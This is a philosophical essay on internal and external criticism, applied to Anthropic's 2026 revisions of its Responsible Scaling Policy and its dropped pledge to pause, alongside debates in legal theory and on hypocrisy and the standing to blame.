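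The great advantage of the weak form is that the critic doesn't have to defend the standard. This may explain why, as Mint notes, both supporters of faster AI development and advocates of slowing it down have backed the campaign against Anthropic. The signatories of its statement include Guillaume Verdon, who is known online for promoting faster progress, and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who wants the race to advanced AI to stop. They can agree that Anthropic weakened its pledge to pause, even though they would probably never agree on when a company should do so.

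People often mix this kind of criticism with other kinds. The physicist Max Tegmark, another signatory, said that Anthropic's leaders warn in public that self-improving AI could cause human extinction, but that in private they are "pedal to the metal". He also urged investors to think twice before risking "the lives of their loved ones" (The National, *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say*, 2026). His first criticism is about inconsistency and his second is about danger. Anthropic's leaders could answer the first by ending their warnings, but that would not make anyone safer.

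It isn't clear that Tegmark has found an inconsistency. Someone can consistently think that a technology could be disastrous and that they should build it, if they believe others will build it more carelessly. Amodei has held roughly this view since he founded Anthropic. To show that he contradicts himself, a critic would have to show that the company is going faster than this view could justify.

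Jaeggi's stronger kind of criticism concerns norms that a practice needs in order to work, and contradictions that people can't remove just by following those norms more closely. Her main example, from Marx, is the capitalist labour market, which depends on treating workers and employers as free and equal parties to a contract but leaves many workers so dependent on employers that their freedom means little. Freedom and equality are therefore more than a pretence, but the market undermines them by operating. Jaeggi thinks both the practice and people's understanding of its norms have to change in such cases.

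Something similar may be true of Anthropic's strategy, which Amodei calls a "Race to the Top". He thinks a successful company with good safety practices can induce others to copy them. When recruits tell him they chose Anthropic for some responsible practice, he writes, he asks them to let the companies they turned down know. He also acknowledges a "real tension", because the strategy works better for a company in the lead, but being in the lead speeds up the whole field. If that is right, Anthropic can't resolve the tension by following its safety policy more carefully. Amodei answers that the company has handled it well, sometimes by giving up revenue or part of its lead. A critic in Jaeggi's manner would have to show that the strategy tends to defeat its own purpose, rather than just involving a difficult trade-off. She would need evidence about how much Anthropic speeds up its rivals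 and how much it improves their safety.

Titus Stahl's *Immanente Kritik* (2013) distinguishes criticism that interprets what people say they value, as Walzer's does, from criticism that starts from norms implicit in what they do. People may follow such norms without noticing them. For Stahl, roughly, a practice contains a norm when its participants recognise one another as entitled to judge whether they are following it. To discover a company's norms, then, we should look at whom it treats as entitled to judge its conduct.

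Anthropic has undertaken to have outside experts review its Risk Reports in certain circumstances, and it wants their verdicts to "carry significant weight in the eyes of the public as well as our employees". On Stahl's account, this is evidence that evaluating its safety claims is already a practice that includes people who don't work there. It doesn't show that the practice includes everybody, because Anthropic selects the reviewers, and asking particular people to judge your work doesn't invite everyone to do so. But Anthropic also publishes the reviews and reports for the general public, and it would be strange to do that while denying that the public may form a view.

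### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) is a good case for trying out these kinds of criticism, because both versions are public and the company explained its reasons for the change.

In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the last version before the rewrite, Anthropic described the policy as a "public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless it had measures in place to keep the risk acceptable. If a model needed a set of protections called ASL-3 and Anthropic couldn't provide them at once, the company could use interim measures that gave the same level of assurance. If it had no adequate interim measures, Anthropic would replace the model with a weaker one or, if the risk was theft, delete the model's weights (the numbers learned in training). Meanwhile, it wouldn't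 train any model that was as capable or more so. If a model in training reached that level, Anthropic would pause its training until the necessary security was in place.

This pledge was narrower than some accounts of it suggest. The detailed instructions for pausing applied to ASL-3, which Anthropic had already put into effect for some models in May 2025. It hadn't yet worked out what the higher levels would involve. Under a footnote, Anthropic might also lower its own requirements if another developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, and this posed a serious risk to the world. The reason was that Anthropic would then be adding little to the danger. It would also publicly acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act.

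Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February. In it the company says of its industry-wide recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". An appendix preserves a duty to delay development in two situations, both of which concern models able to speed up research dramatically:

- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It must then delay until it can make a strong case that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
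- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong case of this kind. It must then delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

If Anthropic is level with a rival whose safeguards are poor, neither situation applies, so the new policy doesn't oblige it to wait. The old policy also allowed for such a rival, so the important change is to the default. Version 2.2 required Anthropic to stop unless it invoked the footnote, whereas version 3.0 allows it to continue unless it has good evidence about its competitors. Anthropic admits in the appendix that it often won't have enough information to tell.

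Version 3.0 is no longer in force. Anthropic revised it in April to make clear that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit, even if the policy doesn't require it. Later that month it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body it consults on policy changes, the power to ask for outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. In May it revised one of the thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which has since replaced these versions, keeps the appendix on competitors and the argument that one developer can't make the world safe by stopping alone, and it doesn't restore the unilateral pledge.

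Anthropic's main argument for the rewrite was that if a careful developer pauses while careless ones carry on, the careless ones set the pace and the careful one can no longer do useful safety research. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* reports.

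In the post announcing version 3.0, Anthropic also said that the old thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing those tests didn't show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial didn't settle the question, partly because newer models were available by the time it ended. Anthropic added that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that some of the higher protections might be impossible for one company to achieve. It considered defining those protections so that they would be easy to meet, but decided this would "undermine the intended spirit of the RSP".

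Critics described the change differently. On 1 April, thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had "importantly broke[n] promises, that people relied upon", and had made it harder for companies and governments to trust one another. He also thanked Anthropic for admitting in advance that it wouldn't keep the promises. The signatories of the November statement say that the company has "quietly weakened its safety pledges". Anthropic announced the February change on its website with a long explanation, so "quietly" is unfair to that change, though the signatories may have had other changes in mind.

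thezvi, in a second post called *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, concluded that the new policy was "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", partly because the company could change it at any time. But the board could change the old policy too. If the power to amend a policy turns its promises into plans, then the old pledge was also a plan, and Anthropic didn't break a promise by dropping it. thezvi could answer that the old pledge was specific enough for people to rely on, whereas the new policy mostly asks for a "strong argument" that Anthropic itself will judge. This is a reasonable distinction, but it is a difference of degree. Version 3.0 still contains some definite undertakings, such as the schedule for Risk Reports.

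Scanlon's principle helps to separate the issues in deciding whether Anthropic broke a promise. The company called its policy a public commitment and hoped that rivals would copy it, so it evidently meant people to take it seriously. Amodei says that many recruits joined because of Anthropic's responsible practices, although he doesn't say that the pledge to pause was one of those practices. Nobody released the company from the pledge. But people who read the policy closely knew that the board could amend it and that a reckless competitor might lead Anthropic to lower its requirements.

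But Anthropic didn't claim that this had happened. It wrote in version 3.0 that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen", but was likely enough to prepare for. Someone who took a job there in 2025 after reading the footnote might have expected the company to relax its safeguards only when a competitor forced it to. In its favour, Anthropic says it made the change before reaching the higher levels of danger, so it withdrew the promise before the time came to keep it. If a friend promises to lend you his car in June and tells you in March that he won't, he has at least given you time to make other arrangements. You may still have a complaint, especially if you have already sold your own car. The charge of promise-breaking is strongest when it is made by, or on behalf of, people who gave something up because of the pledge.

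Nine months later Anthropic delayed a model anyway. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that on 30 November Amodei delayed training of the company's next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment, and that the delay could last longer if Anthropic wasn't satisfied by January. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, describes the same decision as a pause in the general release of new models. The difference matters when comparing the decision with the old pledge, which covered both training and release, because a company can keep training a model it isn't releasing.

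So the loss of the pledge doesn't mean that Anthropic would never pause. A critic might ask why it was willing to delay alone in November but unwilling to promise to do so in February. Anthropic could fairly answer that a delay of several weeks, which it can end when it likes, commits it to much less than a promise to stop for as long as it takes. But under the old policy, outsiders could argue that Anthropic had to stop, and that it couldn't start again until it had met a published condition. They can't argue this about the November delay, because Amodei presented it as the company's own choice and Anthropic will decide when it has done enough.

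### Lowering the standard

Weak immanent criticism is limited because a company can close the gap between what it does and what it said it would do by promising less. Suppose that in 2027 Anthropic trains a model that calls for better security than the company can provide, while an equally advanced rival has weak safeguards. Under version 2.2, an outsider could have told Anthropic either to pause or to invoke the footnote and admit how dangerous the situation was. Under the new policy, the same training run might not break any rule about pausing, even though the model would be just as dangerous.

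A company may lower a standard for reasons other than escaping criticism. In October 2024 Anthropic extended the interval between its evaluations from three months to six because the shorter interval had led to rushed work, and the less frequent evaluations may well have been better. A critic therefore has to explain why the old standard was better, not just quote it or point out that the company lowered it.

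She can still use some of Anthropic's own statements to criticise it. In version 3.0 the company addresses this manoeuvre directly, saying that it will "strive to avoid" making the goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap less ambitious "simply because we are unable to achieve them". It also keeps an archive of goals it has completed or meaningfully modified, with the original wording, so outsiders can check the changes for themselves. But the commitment covers only the Roadmap, the company promises only to strive, and it could remove that sentence too.

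The recommendations for the whole industry are more useful to a critic. Anthropic no longer commits to meeting such standards alone, but it hasn't changed its view of what safety requires. thezvi argues that since the recommendations describe what it would take to keep the world safe, anything less from Anthropic must be insufficient by its own account. This doesn't prove that Anthropic must meet them alone. A government can believe that all countries should disarm without being obliged to disarm first. But the critic can say that the risk isn't under control by the company's own standard, and the company can't answer by pointing to its change of policy. Anthropic accepts a version of this point, since it promises to acknowledge in its Risk Reports when it thinks a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if other companies' models are just as dangerous.

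Jaeggi's and Stahl's methods are also harder to evade, because they don't depend on the wording of a policy. As long as Anthropic tries to influence other companies by example, it needs people to believe that its example is a good one, whatever it has promised. It could abandon that strategy only by giving up much of its reason for building these models. A company that never claimed to set an example would be much less vulnerable to this criticism, and it might be more dangerous than Anthropic. If immanent criticism were the only kind available, companies that made fewer promises would be open to less criticism.

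### Standards the company never adopted

A critic can instead start from a standard that doesn't depend on what the company has said. One candidate is a duty not to impose a grave risk on people who haven't agreed to it. If a chemical plant might poison the town downwind, residents can object without having read the plant's safety manual, even if the plant has followed it perfectly.

The duty needs qualification, because almost everything we do puts someone at risk. If I needed the consent of everybody I might injure, I could never drive a car. Sven Ove Hansson, in *The Ethics of Risk* (2013), suggests that each of us has a right not to be exposed to risk by others, but that this right is overridden when the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to our advantage. Drivers endanger one another, for example, but they all benefit from the roads and live under the same traffic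 laws.

It is much less clear that AI development meets this condition. Amodei expects it to bring great progress in medicine and in reducing poverty, which could benefit nearly everyone. But the farmer has had no say in how much risk is worth taking for those benefits, and the people who decide stand to gain far more than she does. Anthropic uses a different test. It says it aims to ensure, "from the perspective of the world at large", that the benefits of its models exceed their costs. A model could pass this test while leaving some people much worse off, since gains to others might outweigh their losses. So the critic and the company may disagree about the standard itself, and neither can settle that disagreement by quoting Anthropic's policy.

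An independent critic may still quote the company, but for another purpose. In November 2026 four nonprofit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, alleging that they had knowingly created technology that poses catastrophic risks. CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* reports that the groups cited Amodei's 2025 suggestion of a 25% chance that AI development would lead to disastrous outcomes. They used his words as evidence of the danger and of what the companies knew. If Amodei disowned the estimate, the groups would have weaker evidence, but the standard they want to apply would be the same. Tegmark's charge of inconsistency, by contrast, depends on Anthropic continuing to issue its warnings.

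Anthropic's best defence against independent critics is that stopping would make things worse. This is a stronger claim than the excuse that someone else would do it anyway. A factory can't justify polluting a river by pointing out that other factories pollute it too, but its owners would have a real argument for staying open if closing would lead its neighbours to pollute more. Whether Anthropic is in this position depends on disputed facts. Amodei believes the company reduces overall risk by improving its rivals' behaviour, while the Center for AI Safety believes Anthropic has done more than any other company to advance AI that improves itself. Even if Amodei is right, his argument justifies moving only as fast as Anthropic must to have this influence.

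Independent criticism doesn't require any tie to the company, including employment or agreement with its policy. The people who live near the chemical plant have a tie to it, since its accidents could kill them, but a visiting engineer who noticed a cracked tank could be just as right to say that the owners were endangering the town. A global catastrophe would threaten everyone, as an accident at the plant would threaten the townspeople, so it is hard to find a critic without that kind of tie.

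Bernard Williams argued in *Internal and External Reasons* (1979) that a person has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation connects it to something he already cares about. If he is right, a critic who tells a company that it has a reason to stop is relying on the company's own motives. But Williams also said that we can call someone cruel or selfish when he doesn't care about the things we think he should. So his view would limit what the critic can say about the company's reasons, but she could still call its conduct dangerous or unjust. With Anthropic, she can probably appeal to the company's own motives, because the people who run it say that they want to prevent catastrophes. Amodei writes that if they came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely, "we would stop".

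## The dispute among legal scholars over internal and external criticism

Hart used the word "internal" for an attitude people can take to a rule, whereas Ronald Dworkin, his successor as professor of jurisprudence at Oxford, used it for a way of doing legal theory. Dworkin wrote that his book *Law's Empire* (1986) "takes up the internal, participants' point of view", and he thought other legal theorists should adopt it too.

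Dworkin saw law as largely a matter of argument. Two lawyers can agree on what the statutes and earlier cases say and still disagree about whether a widow can sue the company that employed her husband. A historian might explain why judges at the time tended to side with employers, but that wouldn't settle whether the widow had a claim. Dworkin thought a theorist who wanted to help with such questions had to argue about them as a judge would, by looking for the principles that show the law in its best light.

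Tamanaha reconstructs Dworkin's reasoning roughly as follows.

1. Law is an activity governed by norms, and it has a meaning for the people who take part in it.
2. We can study it externally or internally.
3. External theories haven't been useful to participants.
4. So legal theory must be internal.
5. Taking the internal view means making the law the best it can be.

The fourth step assumes that legal theory should be useful to participants, but a historian of law may have no such aim. Tamanaha also objects to the fifth step. Some scholars think the way to improve the law is to criticise it wholesale, and he thinks they must be free to do so. Otherwise, theorists would have to present even a wicked legal system in the best light. Dworkin could answer that his method allows such criticism, because someone who looks for the best justification of a wicked system may find that it has none.

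Hart replied in the postscript to *The Concept of Law*, published in 1994, after his death. He agreed that a theory of law must take account of how participants see it, but denied that the theorist has to share their view. He seems right, because someone can accurately explain why a critic loved a film without having liked it herself, and her explanation is still only a description, even though it describes a value judgement. But Dworkin was also right that we can't learn from her explanation whether the film is any good.

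Outsiders can use Dworkin's method. His participants are people who argue about what the law requires, and he wrote about judging without having been a judge. Anthropic's policy, for example, requires the company to delay certain models if it has a "significant lead" over its competitors. An outsider who argues that a four-month lead is significant, because the purpose of the clause is to make the company use any spare time for safety, is a participant in Dworkin's sense.

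Another of Dworkin's claims leaves outsiders less room to criticise. According to the legal theorist Michael Moore, whom Tamanaha quotes, Dworkin held that we must judge each interpretive practice by its own standards of validity, objectivity and even truth. If this applied to a company's risk assessments, a statistician couldn't object that a sample was too small unless the company's own researchers would count that as a fault. Tamanaha replies, as he does to Winch, that institutions within one society share most of their standards of evidence.

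### The judge who cites Madison

American law professors often combine external and internal work. They use economics or political science to explain what officials do, and then advise judges on what to do. Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, in *Inside or Outside the System?* (2013), argue that this often involves a mistake they call the inside/outside fallacy. A scholar diagnoses a problem by assuming that officials pursue their own interests, and then prescribes a remedy that will work only if some of those officials are public-spirited.

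Their main example is the judge who cites James Madison. In *Federalist* 51, an essay defending the proposed US Constitution, Madison argued that ambition must counteract ambition. He didn't rely on presidents, legislators or judges to care about the balance of power. If the members of each branch defended their own power, no branch could take over the others. Liberty would be a by-product, much as low prices can result from competition between greedy shopkeepers.

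Suppose the president and Congress are fighting over who can dismiss the head of an agency. A judge cites Madison to show that politicians are ambitious, and concludes that the courts must be an impartial referee. But Madison counted the judiciary among the ambitious branches. If he was right, the judge is probably trying to increase the power of the courts, and we have no reason to trust her as a referee. Posner and Vermeule think she is in a worse position than a professor who makes the same argument, because she casts doubt on her own sincerity.

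On Madison's theory, impartial judges could even do harm. If judges and legislators gave proper weight to the president's legitimate interests, while the president thought only about his own power, his legitimate interests would in effect count twice and his power would keep growing.

Posner and Vermeule don't claim that officials are always selfish, or that nobody can make this kind of argument consistent. A scholar could argue that judges have different motives from politicians, or that people rise above their interests in a crisis. She could also limit herself to advising officials on how to serve their own interests. Some critics of the Bush administration did this when they argued that torture was self-defeating because prisoners would lie to make it stop. Posner and Vermeule prefer this last approach, although they admit that it leaves an adviser with little to say unless doing the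 right thing also serves the official's interests and the official hasn't noticed.

Posner and Vermeule also recommend proposing changes to the rules instead of asking people to behave better under the existing ones, but they warn that this may only move the problem. When two other scholars suggested that "we" might use legal rules to restrain strong political parties, Posner and Vermeule asked who "we" were, since the parties control the legislature that would have to pass the rules.

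### Barzun's reply

The legal scholar Charles Barzun replied in *Getting Substantive* (2013) that the people they criticised had an obvious defence. Judges do a different job from politicians, under different norms, and US federal judges have life tenure and protected salaries. Barzun compares this to a proposal to stop footballers from faking fouls by increasing the penalty. The proposal assumes that players will cheat and that referees will apply the rule honestly, and those assumptions are consistent.

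Posner and Vermeule had anticipated the point about tenure. They thought tenure frees judges to follow their own preferences, which are often partisan. When judges disagree, they wrote, the best predictor of a judge's vote is generally the party of the president who appointed her. Barzun accepts that this may be true, but it is a claim about how judges behave, and Posner and Vermeule had said their complaint was only about consistency.

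Posner answered on his website that the complaint didn't depend on any such claim. The judge may well say that she is public-spirited and that only politicians are ambitious, but then she has to abandon Madison's argument and supply her own. She also has to explain why politicians can't be public-spirited if judges can, because the courts may not need to intervene if politicians are public-spirited.

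Posner is right about a judge who relies on Madison, because Madison's argument also covered judges. But a scholar who cites research on the partisanship of legislators needn't have said anything about judges. She hasn't contradicted herself, but she has left out a premise that we may want to hear before we accept her remedy.

Barzun also accuses Posner and Vermeule of the fallacy they find in others. They ask other scholars to reason more carefully, and they object to some legal arguments because officials in a democracy should give their real reasons in public. Yet professors want esteem, influence and higher salaries. If we must explain people's behaviour by self-interest, there is no point in asking professors to reason better unless it would help their careers. Posner and Vermeule can reply that they never said everyone was self-interested. They only asked scholars who do say so to keep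 that assumption when they propose remedies.

### Three distinctions under one name

Barzun noticed that Posner and Vermeule used "inside" inconsistently. They say in one place that someone taking the internal perspective sees judges as public-spirited, and in another that supposing judges are public-spirited means imagining them outside the political system. Barzun argues in *Inside-Out* (Barzun, 2015) that legal scholars more generally have used one name for three distinctions since Hart and Dworkin.

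One distinction is between people who follow a rule because they accept it and people who follow it only for what they can get out of it. It is a substantive distinction about how people behave, and it is close to the contrast Shapiro draws between Hart's internal point of view and Holmes's bad man. Barzun objects to this distinction least, though he thinks it misleading to call it a difference of perspective.

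The other two are about method, meaning the kinds of explanation and argument a legal scholar should use. One contrasts the perspective of participants with those of non-participants, such as economists. Barzun argues that only very controversial views about knowledge or reality could justify choosing one perspective in advance and excluding the rest. He thinks we should judge a method by how good its explanations are.

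He mainly argues that people mostly use the methodological distinctions to shield their views from criticism. For example, some neuroscientists and philosophers doubt that we have free will. Lawyers have replied that these doubts are irrelevant to participants in the legal system, because the criminal law assumes that people are responsible for what they do. But everybody already knew that the doubts come from outside the law. If they are sound, the law may still be punishing people who don't deserve it.

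Barzun points out that for most of the twentieth century legal theorists didn't think of philosophy, history or sociology as "outside" law. *Barzun on the Two Harts* (2020) reports his later argument that H. L. A. Hart's influence has affected how scholars read earlier work too. Scholars describe a well-known set of teaching materials by another Hart, Henry Hart, as an "internal" account of law, and Barzun thinks this description reflects H. L. A. Hart's influence more than the content of the materials.

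Outsiders can shield their views in the same way. Tamanaha complained in 1996 that scholars used the distinction to protect participants from criticism, but he thought they more often used it to dismiss participants' beliefs. His example is the critical legal studies movement, whose members said they looked at law "from the outside". Tamanaha calls this claim a "rhetorical feint" because they taught in law schools and mostly analysed legal doctrine. The claim let them treat other lawyers as deluded without first showing that those lawyers were wrong.

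### Barzun's exchange with Kessler and Pozen

Barzun later had a similar argument with Jeremy Kessler and David Pozen, who had studied how theories about judging change over time. One such theory is originalism, which holds that judges should follow the original meaning of the Constitution. In Kessler and Pozen's account, such a theory begins as a simple procedure that is supposed to settle a political conflict. Critics point out values it leaves out, and its supporters modify it to take account of them. After several rounds of this, the theory contains the same conflicts it was supposed to rise above. If lawyers keep using it anyway, Kessler and Pozen suspect they do so for reasons other than the official ones, such as advancing their careers.

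Barzun thought the history was probably correct, but he doubted it would help a lawyer who wanted to know whether to be an originalist. Kessler and Pozen (2017), in *Some Legal Realism About Legal Theory*, replied that he was privileging the internal point of view. They agreed that the real reasons for a theory's survival can't show that it is false. But they argued that lawyers also choose theories by their effects, and so would want to know that a theory no longer delivers what its founders promised. They thought their own version of the distinction was clear enough. The reasons a theory's supporters give for it are internal, and any others are external.

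In *Some Realism about Internal and External Points of View*, Barzun denied that he was ruling out their questions. He objected that the evidence couldn't answer them. If originalists get cited and become judges, this may be because originalism is good for careers, or because people find it convincing. He thought a lawyer would do better to ask how much guidance the Constitution's text gives, or whether talk of original meaning hides the discretion judges have. He wasn't protecting originalists, since these questions are uncomfortable for them.

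Barzun objects to assigning internal and external explanations each to a "point of view", because sociologists will then always find external causes and lawyers internal ones. Doing so also makes it easy for both sides to avoid an argument, since one can call a criticism "purely external" and the other can say his opponent is "locked in an internal point of view". Barzun does accept calling a particular cause internal or external to a practice, because people can then investigate which causes matter more.

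### "You would see it differently from inside"

People who argue about AI companies use some of the same arguments as these scholars, although none of the scholars was writing about the companies. Suppose a critic says that a week was too short a time for a company to test a model before releasing it. An employee might reply that the company used fifty times as many computers as it did last year, so a week was long enough. If this is true, it answers the criticism, or at least gives the critic something to check.

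The employee might say instead that the critic would see it differently from inside. She may well, since she would have different colleagues, more information and perhaps shares in the company. But this prediction doesn't explain why her view would change. She might have learned something about the tests, or she might just want to get on with the people she works with. Until we know which, the employee has classified her criticism as an outsider's without answering it.

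The employee may know something he isn't allowed to disclose, so his reply is some evidence that a good answer exists. The strength of that evidence depends on how far we can trust him and how much more employees know than outsiders. Sam McCandlish's point that most research happens within the companies is more useful, because it gives a reason and we can see which criticisms that reason affects.

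Sometimes the employee means that the critic has misunderstood a technical term. That can fully answer the criticism, but the employee has to say which term and what it means.

Critics make the same mistake when they tell an employee that he only thinks the model is safe because he works for the company. His salary and shares are a good reason to check what he says, but they don't show that the model is dangerous.

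### Asking profit-seekers for restraint

Some people who worry about AI safety think we should treat AI developers as ordinary profit-maximisers, whatever they say about their missions. This argument doesn't assume that anyone at these companies is greedy. Training the most capable models takes enormous computing power, which almost no one can pay for except large technology companies and investors who want a return. These funders won't spend billions on a developer that might refuse on grounds of conscience to release its model when they could fund a rival that would release it. So a developer that puts safety before profit will eventually fall behind, and those that stay at the frontier will behave as if they cared only about profit.

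OpenAI is the usual example. In November 2023 the board of the nonprofit that controlled the company dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Microsoft, its biggest investor, offered to hire him and any staff who wanted to follow, and he returned to his job within days. People who accept the profit argument conclude that an unusual corporate structure won't restrain a developer for long. They also expect developers to drop their safety frameworks when these become costly, and regard their policy teams as lobbyists.

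A critic who believed all this and then asked the developers to pause voluntarily for the good of humanity would commit the fallacy Posner and Vermeule describe. By her own account, any developer that agreed would lose its funding to one that refused. Barzun quotes two economists, Brendan O'Flaherty and Jagdish Bhagwati, who thought that giving public-spirited advice to a self-interested government made no more sense than telling dinosaurs to wear overcoats.

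The critic can avoid the fallacy by asking governments to act instead, which follows naturally from the profit argument. Posner and Vermeule also recommend this, since it changes the rules rather than relying on anyone to behave better under the old ones. But they would ask who has the power and the motive to change the rules. The critic probably also thinks that AI companies lobby hard against strict laws, so she has to explain why legislators won't give in. She could say that politicians want votes and voters want regulation. This is consistent, because it gives politicians a selfish reason to act, but it will work only if enough voters care about AI to outweigh the lobbying.

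Critics can also appeal to a company's own interests. Customers prefer a model that reliably does what they ask, so some safety research pays for itself. But this appeal fails when it matters most, because a company may gain more from being first with a new capability than from being careful with it.

Or the critic could soften her diagnosis and say that companies usually, but not always, put profit first. Posner and Vermeule discuss officials who are selfish 95 per cent of the time and public-spirited for the other 5 per cent. They don't think the percentages alone justify a remedy, because we also need some reason to expect officials to be public-spirited where the remedy requires it. AI companies seem least likely to be public-spirited when a pause would be most expensive. A critic who held this view could ask for voluntary restraint without contradicting herself, but it would be unwise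 to ask for nothing else.

It is also hard to tell whether the diagnosis is true. Anthropic's delay of its next model in November 2026 looks like evidence against it, but a company that cared only about profit might have done the same to avoid a scandal just after its shares began trading. Both explanations predict the same behaviour, which is the difficulty Barzun raised against Kessler and Pozen. A long delay that nobody outside had demanded, and in which Anthropic lost its lead, would be better evidence of other motives. If a critic would call even that clever marketing, nothing the company could do would count against her view.

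An outside critic can still say that a developer acted wrongly, whatever its motives. The fallacy Posner and Vermeule describe is to propose remedies that depend on people having motives they lack, and they accept that it is coherent to ask what well-motivated officials would do. I can believe that a landlord will always put his profits before repairs, that he ought to mend the stairs anyway, and that the council should make him. The profit argument shows at most that a developer would lose its investors if it stopped, not that it is unable to stop.

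Developers can commit the fallacy too. Amodei may do so when he argues that others would build advanced AI more carelessly. If his reason is that competition makes AI companies careless, he is in the same position as the judge who cites Madison, because Anthropic competes for the same investors and customers. He can reply that Anthropic is different, but he needs a separate argument to show that.

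## When a critic lacks the standing to blame

Sometimes people answer a criticism without denying it. In *Hypocrisy and the Standing to Blame*, Fritz and Miller imagine that Jeff and Kate both cheat on a law school entrance exam. When Jeff reproaches Kate for cheating, she calls him a hypocrite and asks who he is to blame her. Her objection is that he lacks the standing to blame her, even if she did wrong.

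A developer could say the same to an outside critic, but the effect of doing so is easy to overestimate. Kate is blameworthy for cheating whether or not Jeff has standing, and his reproach might even do some good, for instance by shaming her into withdrawing her application. Jeff may have excellent evidence that she cheated, but producing it wouldn't answer her objection. Patrick Todd, in *A Unified Account of the Moral Standing to Blame*, contrasts this with a critic who has only heard rumours and can put things right by finding out more. Fritz and Miller treat a lack of standing as a weighty reason against blaming someone, but one that other reasons could outweigh, so on their view it doesn't settle whether Jeff should keep quiet.

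### Setting a demand aside

In *Understanding Standing*, Herstein (2017) tries to explain what a person in Kate's position is entitled to do. If a friend asks me for a lift to the airport, her request gives me a new reason to drive her, which Herstein calls a directive-reason. If she will miss her flight without my help, that gives me another reason, which I would have even if she hadn't asked. If she has always refused to do such favours for me, Herstein thinks I may turn down her request without considering how much weight it deserves. But her selfishness doesn't entitle me to ignore the fact that she will miss her flight.

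Herstein thinks that a request can still give someone a reason to act when the person making it lacks standing. He imagines twin daughters whose parents both smoke. The parents beg one of them not to start and say nothing to the other. The first daughter could reply that they smoke themselves, but she could also overlook this and decide not to smoke because they asked, and it would be odd to call her irrational. So the hypocritical request must have given her a reason that her sister lacks. Herstein concludes that the target of such a demand is permitted, but not required, to leave it out of her deliberations. Herstein and Malcai (2025), in *The Procedural Nature of Moral Standing*, compare this to a rule that lets judges exclude illegally obtained evidence, which affects how a court reaches its verdict but isn't a reason to acquit anybody.

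Suppose a developer with poor safeguards demands that Anthropic delay a model because its filters are easy to get round. On Herstein's account, Anthropic may disregard the demand. But if the filters are easy to get round, that is a reason to delay the model whoever points it out, and Anthropic would be wrong to dismiss it along with the demand. Herstein complains that people sometimes abuse charges of hypocrisy in this way.

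This permission is probably worth less to a company than to a friend. Requests from friends and parents carry weight because of who makes them, but Anthropic probably has no reason to publish a test simply because a stranger told it to. A stranger's criticism gets most of its force from the facts she mentions, and she doesn't need standing to mention them.

### Hypocrisy and complicity

In *Casting the First Stone* (2006), the philosopher G. A. Cohen described two ways of silencing a critic without answering the criticism. One is to say "Look who's talking", and the other is to say "You're involved in it yourself".

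Kate could say "Look who's talking" to Jeff, but Fritz and Miller don't think his own cheating is enough to make him a hypocrite. He could blame her without hypocrisy if he also blamed himself. They define a hypocrite as someone who is at fault and is disposed to blame others for that fault but not herself, without a good reason for the difference. In their view, we have the right to blame one another because we are equal as persons. A hypocrite exempts herself from a norm that applies to everyone, so she implicitly rejects this equality. By rejecting the basis of her right to blame, she forfeits the right, much as a son who disowns his parents can't return years later and claim his inheritance.

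The last step of this argument is the most doubtful. A man who thinks he is superior to everybody else also rejects the equality of persons, but he doesn't forfeit his right not to be assaulted. Fritz and Miller make an exception for inalienable rights and could say that the right not to be assaulted is one of them, but then they would have to explain why the right to blame isn't inalienable too.

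R. Jay Wallace had already based an account of hypocrisy on equality in 2010. He argued that people who blame others commit themselves to examining their own conduct, and that a hypocrite treats her own interest in avoiding disapproval as more important than other people's. Todd objects that people can be hypocrites even when they blame someone in private, or blame a villain in *Game of Thrones*, who has no interests to neglect.

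Todd thinks critics lack standing when they aren't committed to the values they invoke. He imagines a shopkeeper who is furious with shoplifters but would gladly shoplift himself if he had a car to get to other shops. This man has stolen nothing, so Fritz and Miller wouldn't count him as a hypocrite, but Todd thinks he has no more standing than a shopkeeper who steals. Isserow (2022) disagrees in *Subjunctive Hypocrisy*, arguing that what a critic would do doesn't affect her standing the way her actual wrongdoing can.

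This disagreement matters because developers may tell their critics, "You would do the same in our position". Todd points out that this can mean two things. It may mean that the critic doesn't really care about safety, which would challenge her standing. Or it may mean that anybody would do the same under such pressure from competitors. In that case the company is excusing its conduct, and whether the excuse is good doesn't depend on who the critic is.

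Cohen illustrated "You're involved in it yourself" with a Nazi officer who condemns a soldier for obeying the officer's own orders. The soldier deserves condemnation, but the officer is in no position to condemn him. Todd replies with a commander who secretly opposes the Nazis. To keep up appearances, he has to order someone to watch for escaping prisoners, so he picks the soldier he thinks most likely to let them go. The soldier raises the alarm and the prisoners die. This commander can surely blame the soldier, even though he gave the order. Todd concludes that complicity removes standing only when it shows that the critic isn't committed to the relevant values.

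The philosopher Matt King describes a case that is harder for Todd to explain. Charlie takes Linus, who is trying to lose weight, to a restaurant next to an ice cream shop, and then scolds him for buying an ice cream. Todd says we object to the scolding because Charlie evidently doesn't care much about the diet. But Charlie may have chosen the restaurant because he thought Linus needed practice resisting temptation. He would still seem badly placed to scold, at least until he admitted his own part. So Todd may be wrong that complicity matters only as evidence of a lack of commitment.

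### Other people's business

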